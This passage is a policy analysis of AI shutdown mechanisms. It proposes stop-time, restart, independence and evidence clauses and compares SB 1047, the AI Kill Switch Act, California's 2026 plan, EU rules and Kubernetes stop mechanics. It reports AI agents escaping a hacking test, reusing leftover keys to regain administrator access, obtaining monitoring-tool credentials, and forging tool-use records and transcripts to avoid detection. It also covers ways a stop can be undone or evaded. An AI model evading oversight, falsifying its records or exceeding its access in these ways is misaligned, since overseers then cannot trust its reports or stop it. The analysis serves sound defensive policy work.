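OpenAI says it wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. Its letter to House Democrats Casar and Doris Matsui, which Casar dates 31 August 2026, said that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to a Reuters report carried by the Indian Express, *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. For now, the process still depends on people, as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out. OpenAI did not give Congress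 the logs of the incident, and Casar called the response insufficient. Outsiders can work out from the published timeline how long some stages took, but without the logs they cannot count the agents' actions in each one.

In the two-cloud example, an automatic pause would remove the decision from the stop time, which would fall to 2 + 0 + 1 + 5 + 2 = 10 minutes. The number of actions would fall to 20,000. The safety team would still take its 30 minutes, but the agents would be idle for most of that time.

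The cost is that some alarms are false. The team starts its review at minute 2 and finishes at minute 32, and the agents have been stopped since minute 10. A spurious trip, a shutdown that nobody needed, therefore costs 22 minutes of work, or 44,000 delayed actions. A real alarm, by contrast, is one in which the early pause prevents 60,000 harmful actions. If a harmful action costs ten times as much as a delayed one, and *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, pausing first is better on average when

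600,000 × *p* > 44,000 × (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above about 7 percent. On these figures the company should pause first even if 13 of every 14 alarms turn out to be false.

The result changes if only ten of the agents are faulty. Pausing all 1,000 then prevents 600 harmful actions, which count as much as 6,000 delayed ones, but delays more than 43,000 actions by agents that are working properly. The pause would do about seven times as much harm as it prevented, even though the alarm was real. If the company can pause only the ten, the threshold returns to 7 percent. Being able to pause only the faulty agents is therefore a large part of what makes a fast automatic pause worthwhile.

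Trading firms already have to pause first in some situations. RTS 6 requires a limit on how often a trading strategy can repeat itself, and a system that reaches the limit must switch off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Knight had automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group, but nothing similar on the router that failed. That morning, it added unwanted positions at an average of about $2 million a second. The account where they accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders.

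### How the real figures compare

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Knight, first wrong order to last | About 45 minutes |
| OpenAI in July 2026, final alert to first test runs stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI in July 2026, final alert to last known copy stopped | 10 days |
| OpenAI's new procedure, page to decision | At most 30 minutes |
| RTS 6, event to alert | At most 5 seconds |
| Two clouds, review first | 40 minutes |
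| Two clouds, pause first | 10 minutes |

These intervals cover different stages, so they do not form a ranking, but they show that the same time limit can be adequate in one setting and useless in another. Knight averaged about 89,000 trades a minute, so 30 minutes of deliberation would have let through about 2.7 million trades. The Hugging Face intrusion developed over days, so 30 minutes would have been quick enough if the right alert had reached someone.

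OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which it was not running on these tests, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI reached that conclusion after studying the incident, so it is weaker evidence of how early the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. In this incident, slow detection mattered far more than any delay in carrying out the stop.

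RTS 6 has the opposite gap. It sets a time limit for detection but only requires firms to act "as soon as possible", although Knight lost most of its 45 minutes deciding what to do. An AI rule should set time limits for both detection and response. It should also specify the system's load during the measurement, because Knight's monitoring tool lagged and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy. RTS 6 requires firms to test their systems and controls once a year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

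> *Stop time.* Everything in scope must stop within ten minutes of the first action that meets a trigger condition. A severe alert must start the pause automatically, with review afterward. The developer must record how long each stage takes and meet the ten-minute limit at twice the highest load of the previous six months.

A tester can measure compliance with this clause by planting a harmless fault that meets the trigger condition and recording when it begins. In a real emergency, investigators may only be able to work out afterwards when the fault began.

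### What remains after the stop

When Knight's orders stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and the $460 million loss came from those. Under RTS 6, the kill function cancels unexecuted orders, and the firm needs a separate arrangement for managing the remaining orders and positions.

For AI agents, residual activity also includes whatever they leave behind for others to use. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model used keys and code from the earlier intrusion, which they found in a shared store, to regain administrator access. Stopping the first group of agents would not have prevented this, because the keys still worked.

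> *Residual activity.* Within 15 minutes of the stop, the operator must list every command that an agent sent but the recipient has not completed, and request cancellation where the recipient still allows it. Every key that the agents held or created must stop working.

If suppliers can still cancel 220 of the 300 orders in the two-cloud example, the residual activity is 80 orders, and it ends when the last delivery arrives. The legislator could set a maximum for the number of residual orders or for how long the activity lasts. A maximum of zero would be unrealistic unless the agents could place only orders that suppliers can cancel.

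The safe state needs its own definition because stopping can itself do harm. RTS 6 requires that a firm be able to shut down its trading system without creating disorderly trading conditions. ESMA likewise suggests gradual procedures to accompany a button that stops everything. There is no general safe state for AI, so a rule has to describe one for each use. For a shop, it could be as simple as this:

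> *Safe state.* When the agents stop, no payment may remain half complete. Each shop must receive a list of its open orders, and its staff must be able to order stock by hand.

The events of early July show why a restart should require more than approval. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents were back on the internet. The leaders handling the response had approved the restart without knowing the most important fact about the problem, which was that agents were using the service to exchange messages. OpenAI reports that another internal team had noticed such messages in late May.

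OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. Approval should also depend on what the approver knows.

> *Restart.* Nothing in scope may restart until a named person outside the team that runs the system approves it in writing. The approval must state what caused the trigger, what has changed since, and which other teams have reported related behaviour. The tester counts every start in the 72 hours after a drill, and any unapproved start is a failure.

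The ten-minute measurement would miss the job that restarts the two-cloud company's servers at 2 a.m., but a 72-hour count would detect it.

### A stop that the system cannot block

On 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, nearly three hours before staff began to stop the test, the agents had obtained some of the tool's credentials. OpenAI does not say that the agents turned the tool off. But credentials that let someone interfere with a monitor could delay the detection stage indefinitely, and credentials for the stop control could likewise delay the stop.

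Financial rules deal with this by separating the people who trade from the people who can stop them. US brokers often let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name. SEC Rule 15c3-5 (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010) requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of the risk controls on those orders, with limited exceptions, so a customer cannot raise its own limits. RTS 6 similarly requires a firm that provides market access to keep its controls separate from its clients' controls. It also requires a second person, who does not report to the trader, to watch trading in real time.

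The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) adds a safeguard outside the firm by requiring that a trading venue be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself. The AI equivalent would be a cloud operator that can end a developer's jobs when the developer's own tools have failed.

> *Independence.* The model and its agents must not be able to reach any key, account or machine that can delay, alter or cancel a stop. At least one organisation other than the developer must be able to carry out the stop on request.

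Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight's router failed, so having the right rule was not enough. According to the SEC, Knight's first review under the rule mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing whether its stop control works but not asking whether an agent could get hold of it.

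### Records that the system cannot alter

According to Casar, investigators of the Hugging Face incident found that agents had faked records of their tool use and tried to alter transcripts to avoid detection. An AI system's own logs are therefore weak evidence of what it did. They can also be weak evidence that it has stopped, since an agent that can forge a record of an action might also omit one.

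RTS 6 addresses this problem in finance by requiring trading firms to check their own logs against those of exchanges, brokers and other business partners, in real time where the partners supply real-time data. The stock-buying agents' actions could similarly be checked against the records of the suppliers and the shops' banks.

> *Evidence.* The operator must copy each record within one minute to storage that no agent can change, and the stop must not delete anything. At least 99.9 percent of the actions that recipients recorded must match an entry in the operator's records.

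In the example of 80,000 actions, this allows 80 to have no matching entry. An investigator would still want to examine those 80, because a system that hid its actions would hide the important ones first.

### Different limits for accidents and adversaries

A single set of limits is unlikely to suit both a program that repeats orders by mistake and one that works to stay running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a classification that a shutdown rule could adapt. It covers catastrophic cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. Accidental loss of control comes from how systems interact, for example when many agents compete for resources faster than people can intervene. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. Each kind has three severity classes,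 with different measures.

| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automated kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the target, use of other AI systems against it |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks, emergency controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing, a coordinated international response |
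| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic measures, like the trading halts on a stock exchange, that engineers set up in advance and can reset quickly. They can end an accident by breaking the connection that drives it. An adversary adapts, so the response has to escalate in deliberate, authorised steps. Responders also have to remove the threat before relaxing containment, since the system may have left dormant copies elsewhere.

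A rule could turn this into time limits. For a class 0 accident, it might require an automatic pause within one minute and allow a restart the same day, once staff have found the cause. For a class 0 adversarial case, it might require isolation of the agents within one minute, a human decision within 30 minutes on whether to stop the whole model, and no restart until a search has found no remaining copies or working keys. In class 1, where officials also have to act, the limit might be two hours, with the local pause already in place. These limits are invented too, and a legislator would have to base real ones on how fast the harm in question develops.

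The two kinds are hard to tell apart in the first minutes. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they set out to escape human control for its own sake. But they got around security controls and forged records, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher accepts that cases can overlap. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw agents using an internal service to get around the network and decided to let the test continue, which gave the agents more time.

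Limits on the first pause should therefore be the same for both kinds, and as short as an accident requires. The rules for restarting should differ, because by then investigators have had time to find out what happened. The classification should also be based on what a system does, because nobody can establish its intentions in an hour. OpenAI is drawing up severity levels on this basis, with triggers such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a scheme, a stock-buying agent that repeats an order by mistake could restart the same morning. One that has altered a log would stay off until the search was complete, even if the altered entry hid only a failed order.

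## What do laws, bills and official guidance ask for?

The two main American bills on AI shutdown, California's SB 1047 and the federal AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, contain no such limits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and his administration produced a plan for new state legislation in November 2026. None of these is law, but legislators will probably borrow from them. The things to look for in each text are what must stop, how fast, at which layer of the deployment stack, and how the company proves that its mechanism works.

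### SB 1047 and the meaning of "full shutdown"

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In the June 2024 version of the bill, as published by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), this meant ending the operation of "any of" three things: the training of the model, the model itself, and all derivatives the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, copies connected to new tools, and copies trained further with a limited amount of computing.

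This definition would have included the derived models and the overlooked checkpoint that OpenAI was still finding in late July 2026. But the phrase "any of", read literally, would have let a developer stop training, leave the model in service and call that a full shutdown.

The shutdown requirement was limited to what the developer controls, to address a fear among people who download and modify models. The committee assured them that their copies would contain no permanent kill switch. In the two-cloud example, the customer's copy would have counted as a derivative outside the developer's control. The developer would have had no duty to stop it, which is reasonable because the developer has no connection to those machines. But the customer would have had no duty either, because the requirement applied only to developers and the customer had not done any training.

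The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any machines that a customer was using to train such a model. "Large" meant at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which is fast enough to pass the bill's training threshold in about twelve days. This duty would have ended with training, even if the operator's machines were then running the finished model for millions of people.

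The California Legislature's digest of the bill says the developer must be able to "promptly" enact a full shutdown, but gives no specific time limit. Engineers and lawyers could disagree about whether that means minutes or days. Proof of compliance would have come mainly from documents. The developer would have had to write down the conditions under which it would shut a model down, review its safety protocol every year and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor. The committee's summary does not list a shutdown drill among the requirements.

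A court could have ordered a full shutdown or the deletion of the model's weights if the Attorney General requested it and there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. In 2025 he signed SB 53 instead. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as a compromise that requires transparency rather than regulatory control. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk and report critical incidents, but the law gives the state no power to stop a model.

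### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would leave the detailed rules to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Within 90 days, the Secretary would have to require each covered company to maintain a technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference
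- cut off users
- suspend access for a particular account, user or "use pattern"
- shut the technology down

The bill does not define the last item on the list. A company could argue that a model is shut down once inference stops, but a regulator could reply that a separate item must mean something more, such as ending training or revoking agents' keys. The bill's definition of an AI system does include software that operates autonomously by using AI, so the stock-buying agents would probably have to stop too.

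The third capability is the most useful addition to SB 1047. A company that can suspend a "use pattern" could block one method of bypassing a model's safeguards without cutting off other users.

The list specifies actions but no device, so a company could carry them out with whatever equipment it has. It sets no stop time, maximum failure rate or interval between tests, and it omits most of the results in the earlier yardstick, such as preventing a restart. Leaving figures out of a statute can be sensible, because the Secretary would have to revisit the rules every year and could shorten a time limit without waiting for Congress. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to set a time limit. The timetable is also odd, because the binding rules are due after 90 days and the government's voluntary standards for shutting down AI are due after 180.

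### Which companies it would cover

A company falls under the bill if it operates a covered technology, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A technology is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

If "technology" means a particular model, a new model has no revenue from the previous year, and its developer could argue that the bill does not apply yet. An internal research model, like the one in OpenAI's July test, might never qualify. If "technology" means a company's whole AI business, it includes both models. The Secretary could clarify this when updating both definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year after that.

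The revenue threshold creates a different gap. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's model weights, trains the model further for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. Only the firm, not the developer, has the operational control needed to stop the agent. But a mid-sized firm could easily earn less than $500 million from the technology, in which case it would have had no duty to prepare for a shutdown.

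### Graduated response

The bill would also require the Secretary to consider a graduated response, with steps short of full shutdown that match the severity and immediacy of the risk. The table shows how these measures would apply to the 1,000 stock-buying agents.

| Measure in the bill | For the stock-buying agents |
|---|---|
| Slow inference, user access or the supply of computing | Each agent takes one action every ten minutes instead of two a minute |
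| Disable or restrict a capability | Agents can draft orders but cannot send them |
| Suspend the technology | Agents pause until the safety team finishes its review |
| Shut it down | The model and all agents stop |
| Move the work to a backup or an earlier version | Shop staff order by hand, or last year's model takes over |

In the earlier example, slowing the agents would mean they take 3,000 actions instead of 60,000 while the safety team decides. The shops would still receive some of their orders, whereas with a pause they would receive none. But slowing is a poor response to an agent that can cause its worst damage in one action, such as deleting a database. An earlier version of the model may also be a poor backup if it has the same fault.

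The Secretary only has to "consider" these measures, along with the risk that a measure disrupts critical infrastructure, so a final rule could omit them. Omitting them would be a mistake, because a company whose only option is to turn everything off will hesitate to use it.

All of the bill's measures are also ones the AI company applies to its own service. Colgan and colleagues set out a longer series of responses to an escaped system. It starts with monitoring, revoking credentials and shutting down the model, then moves to shutting down the data centre, forcing network companies to disconnect it and cutting its electricity. The bill includes none of the last three, which matter when the developer cannot act. This supports their complaint that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision, although the complaint is a little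 unfair to this bill, which lists four technical capabilities.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the technology down.
- The technology hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
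- It behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

An order can be issued only after an incident, so imminent danger is not enough. This limit matters less in practice than it seems to, because the fourth kind of incident is so broad. For example, an agent that buys inventory and has learned to favour one supplier might count as pursuing an unintended goal. The agent's owner is still protected by the requirement that the order be proportionate.

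The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test of hacking skills, so OpenAI could have argued that it was exempt. The government could have answered that the agents left the test when they reached the open internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court could rule for either side. The draft is dated 13 July 2026, the last day of the intrusion and before OpenAI had begun to stop the test, so its drafters are unlikely to have had the case in mind. They could remove the ambiguity by exempting only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

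A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and the telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), tell operators and users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. It must do these things "as soon as practicable", the bill's only standard for speed in an emergency. A Secretary could presumably set a deadline in the order, but a company that first learns of a ten-minute limit during an emergency has no time to build a system that can meet it.

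The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal, so the company may wait up to a week after the order for an answer. It can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This is a reasonable balance for a dangerous model, since an order would be nearly useless if a company could suspend it by filing a form. However, the bill does not limit how long an order lasts or require the Secretary to lift it once the danger is over.

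### Proof and penalties

After the company confirms that it has complied, the Secretary must verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. But the bill doesn't require any check before an emergency, so an emergency could be the first serious test of a shutdown mechanism.

Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that only just meets the revenue threshold would lose a full year of that revenue in 25 days. However, an exception weakens these penalties considerably, because a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The drafters may have been thinking of minor faults, but on a literal reading the exception also covers a stop mechanism that fails when the government orders a stop. A technical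 defect can do its damage in much less than 30 days, as Knight Capital's faulty server did in 45 minutes. A better exception would cover only defects that a company finds before anyone needs the mechanism.

Outsiders would learn little about any of this. Under the bill, freedom-of-information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but does not have to include how long the company took to stop.

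### California's plan of November 2026

Newsom returned to the subject after AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other companies in the summer of 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to officials cited in California Political Review's *AI Kill-Switch Folly* (2026). In September, Newsom ordered two state agencies to study whether the law should require a kill switch, with ongoing outside checks that it works, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

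The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report by the Government Operations Agency, working with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom presented it in Washington on 18 November as "a template" for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*.

The proposal improves on the federal bill mainly by requiring testing before an emergency. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the proposal, explains that every large developer would need a tested shutdown plan and an independent evaluator to check it. Developers would also have to look for ways the shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting, the model copying its weights to another location, or outsiders getting access to the shutdown controls. Such an analysis might have led OpenAI to consider in advance what would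 happen if agents obtained credentials for its monitoring tool.

The plan also covers more of the deployment stack. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*), developers would work with cloud providers to prepare procedures that include stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. In the two-cloud example, the control plane undid the shutdown, and working with the cloud providers could prevent that. According to the plan itself, models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

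Under California's proposal, the developer would be responsible for the first response. The state could step in only if the danger were imminent and the developer unable or unwilling to deal with it, according to Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. To issue an order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu Agency. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measures that remove the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate every shutdown afterwards and update its guidance.

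The duty to lift an order fills a gap in the federal bill. The least-restrictive rule is fair to companies and their customers, but it could slow officials down, because they would have to understand a system before choosing the mildest measure that works. If an official ordered a stop only in Cloud A, the agents' requests would move to Cloud B. The state could avoid this by first ordering a short, broad pause, then narrowing it as engineers explain how the system works.

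Officials would also need to hear about an incident in time to act. The plan would cut the reporting deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Al Bayan reports that the deadline would be 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. Both would be a large improvement on 15 days, which the federal bill would keep. But a fault like Knight's is over in less than an hour, so a state order is useful only against dangers that develop over days. The company's own mechanism has to deal with the faster ones.

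### What has happened to the plan since

Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had turned the recommendations into draft legislation, and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. That is unlikely, because the last legislative session ended on 30 November and all its pending bills died. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli explains that the new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January.

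On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could prepare, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The bills will probably go to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office on 4 January and has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

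Wiblin points out that a law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect the day the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority. Jefferson Public Radio reports that such a law could take effect immediately, but Wiblin says it would take effect about three months after the session ends, which matches the 91 days in the state constitution.

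Even then, the independent evaluators may not be ready. In September 2026, California enacted SB 813, which sets up a system for approving them, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Asianet Newsable reports that the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for evaluators and until December 2027 to finish the main work on the register. A shutdown duty could start earlier if lawmakers let state officials watch the first drills instead of evaluators.

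### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article therefore names a device but also allows an alternative. It refers to a safe state, which neither American bill mentions, but does not define the term or specify how quickly the system must reach that state. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance before putting the system on the market. The duty applies to a system in a particular use, so a hiring tool could comply because its operator can stop it, even if the model behind it continues to serve thousands of other customers. This is appropriate when only the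 hiring tool is faulty, but it would leave a dangerous model running.

The technical standards meant to fill in the detail are late. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or later while the standards are finished.

### Should a government be able to order a stop?

The argument for letting a government order a shutdown is that the company may fail to act. Colgan and colleagues list four ways this could happen: the developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, it may be unable to act, the AI may have compromised the developer's credentials and monitoring, or staff may not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable AI system could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. If an official outside the company could also order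 a shutdown, the AI would have to deceive that official too.

On 27 June, OpenAI decided to continue its test after a warning, which shows that such hesitation happens. The decision is weaker evidence for letting the state order a stop, because no official knew about the warning. That power depends on early reporting, and a company that doesn't recognise an incident won't report it.

Some critics think California lacks the authority to require an off switch. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts can strike down a state law if its burden on that trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The article in California Political Review argues that requiring an off switch in a model that serves the whole country would fail this test. Wiblin, on the other side of the debate, also expects companies to sue California for reaching beyond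 its borders, and over free speech and due process.

The objection is strongest against an order that stops a model everywhere. A company that could not cut off Californians alone would have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did after Washington's order in June. Being able to stop service in one state would make the law easier to defend, but it would do little about an agent that attacks computers worldwide from a data centre in another state.

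The same article calls a California kill switch "whack-a-mole", because copies would run elsewhere and foreign developers could ignore the state. The article is right about copies, and they limit what any government can do alone, but a kill switch could still prevent some harm. The agents in the July incident, for example, ran in a test that OpenAI controlled, and stopping that test earlier would have prevented most of the harm.

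The most serious worry is that officials will use the power badly, and the June order gives critics grounds for it. The government reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply and disclosed no specific threat, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It restored access 19 days later on privately negotiated terms, which gave other companies no guidance. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months before the order, and the two were still in court over that label, so an observer could reasonably wonder how much the order had to do with safety. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

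Raffi Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, objects that the government published no threshold or technical finding, and that there was no independent review or way to contest the order's scope. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, whose Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs that an early version of Mythos found. A stop also takes a tool away from defenders, and officials should weigh that loss. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, sees the episode as evidence that a more stable system of regulation is needed.

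These arguments support writing the power into a statute with conditions, and both Krikorian and the Atlantic Council favour clearer rules over none. The AI Kill Switch Act would meet several of the objections with its list of incidents, its report to Congress and its appeals. It would probably not have authorised the June order, which concerned a way for people to get around Fable 5's safeguards. That fits none of the four kinds of covered incident unless the misuse caused great harm. The Act's broad definition of loss of control would still give a hostile official wide discretion. Requiring a written technical finding within a day or two of the order would reduce the risk of abuse without delaying the stop.

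The companies are not united against the idea. CalMatters reports that Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, found it encouraging that California's plan advances discussion of independent evaluation. His statement does not endorse a state power to shut down Anthropic's models. Cuéllar also co-led the expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international AI rules, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often delayed legislation. The texts on shutdown differ in both their definitions and their scope. Only the June order sets a deadline that a company could miss, and it rested on a law written for exports.

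| Text and status | What must stop | How fast | At which layer | How the company proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version (later vetoed) | Any of: training, the model, derivatives the developer controls | "Promptly", in the bill's digest | Developer's systems, plus computing clusters during training | Written protocol, with an outside audit from 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Inference, user access, chosen accounts or use patterns, and the undefined "technology" | "As soon as practicable" after an order | Mainly the model server and access interface | Confirmation after an order, then a government check |
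| California's plan (recommendations) | Training, agents and access | State orders take effect immediately | Developer's systems, in coordination with cloud providers | Tested plan that an independent evaluator checks |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (law) | One high-risk system | No figure | The application in use | Assessment before the system goes on the market |
| Export-control order of June 2026 (lifted) | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Reportedly 90 minutes | Access interface | No public procedure |

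## What can be stopped in software and services?

Most of the actions these texts call for, such as stopping inference or suspending an account, happen in software. An operator sends a command to a conventional program, which can act within seconds. How much the command stops often depends on default settings, such as how long a program may take to close and how long a digital key stays valid.

### Stopping jobs at the control plane

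Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for managing software on many machines, is a typical control plane. It runs programs in units called pods. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, deleting a pod works like this:

1. The control plane marks the pod as closing and starts a countdown, 30 seconds by default.
2. Management software on the pod's machine runs any clean-up script and signals the program to close. Meanwhile, new requests go to other pods.
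3. When the countdown ends, the management software kills anything still running.

This resembles a category 1 stop on a machine, with a controlled wind-down and then a forced cut-off. However, the pod's owner chooses the length of the countdown. An engineer might set it to ten minutes so that long tasks can finish, which would use up all the stop time allowed by the earlier sample clause. The countdown also starts over if the management software restarts partway through.

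Deleting a pod rarely ends the work. By default, Kubernetes starts the replacement for a job's pod as soon as the old one begins to close, so the job can briefly have more pods running than before the stop. To keep the work stopped, the operator has to change the instruction that creates the pods. The operator can suspend a job that has an end, such as a training run. Its pods then close, and no new ones start until someone resumes it. For a service that runs permanently, such as a model server, the operator sets the target number of copies to zero, as the engineer in the two-cloud example did. Any person or program with the right permission, including the company's own 2 a.m. job, can reverse either setting.

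A job can also have a deadline from the start. When the deadline passes, Kubernetes ends every pod and marks the job as failed, and the job stays off until someone intervenes. This suits agents with a limited task, because the deadline applies even if nobody notices a fault. But if someone suspends the job and later resumes it, the timer restarts from zero.

The control plane cannot stop a pod on a machine it has lost contact with. Suppose the company runs 50 copies of its model server in Cloud A, and two are on a machine that has dropped off the management network. The engineer sets the target to zero, and 48 copies close within half a minute. The other two stay on her list as "Terminating". She can clear them from the list by forcing their deletion. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* explains that the control plane then doesn't wait for confirmation that they have stopped. They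 may run indefinitely, and any agent that can still reach them will get answers. A tester who counted running copies from the control plane's list would record zero, so the tester needs evidence from outside the control plane, such as network traffic.

### Model servers

An operator can stop sending requests to a model server but leave its process running, with the weights in memory. Service can then resume in moments, which makes this a good pause but a weak stop.

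Automatic repair can undo a stop here too. Operators often set Kubernetes to check periodically whether a program responds and to restart it after repeated failures. If an investigator freezes a model server to examine its memory, the restart could erase the evidence, so someone has to turn off the check first.

A server that shuts down in an orderly way also finishes the requests it is already handling. In the two-cloud example, each agent takes an action every 30 seconds, so with the default countdown the last answers could lead to about 1,000 further actions. After that, the agents get no more answers from this model, but they continue with a second model if their owner has configured one as a backup.

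### The access interface

An operator can be more selective at the access interface by stopping individual accounts. Every request carries a key that identifies the account, and the interface rejects requests whose key an operator has closed. If the interface looks up the key each time, the next request fails. If it checks a list that it refreshes every few minutes, requests continue until the next refresh.

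*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a wider set of tools that researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed for incidents with deployed models. A developer can limit how often users send requests, disable a feature, restrict what the model may do, or allow access only to approved users.

Admitting only approved users works better than blocking individual accounts when an attacker opens a new account after each block. Neilon suggests it when responders cannot identify the attackers. Anthropic might have kept Fable 5 open to some customers in June 2026 if it had already verified their nationalities. But everyone not yet approved loses access, and in most incidents nearly all of them will be innocent.

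Neilon adds that these tools do little or nothing for models with public weights, because people can run them without the developer's interface.

### Halting an agent and the agents it started

An agent's program repeatedly gets the next step from the model and carries it out. An operator can halt a session by setting a flag that the program checks before each step, or by killing the program. The flag lets the current step finish, which may take a second for a database query or an hour for a long calculation. Killing the program is faster but may interrupt a payment.

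Developers were discussing this problem well before the incidents of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* called the ability to turn an agent off a crude but "critical backstop". It suggested that businesses deploying agents could be required to let users stop an agent at any time. Users might stop the whole agent or only one category of actions, for instance by revoking its access to financial accounts.

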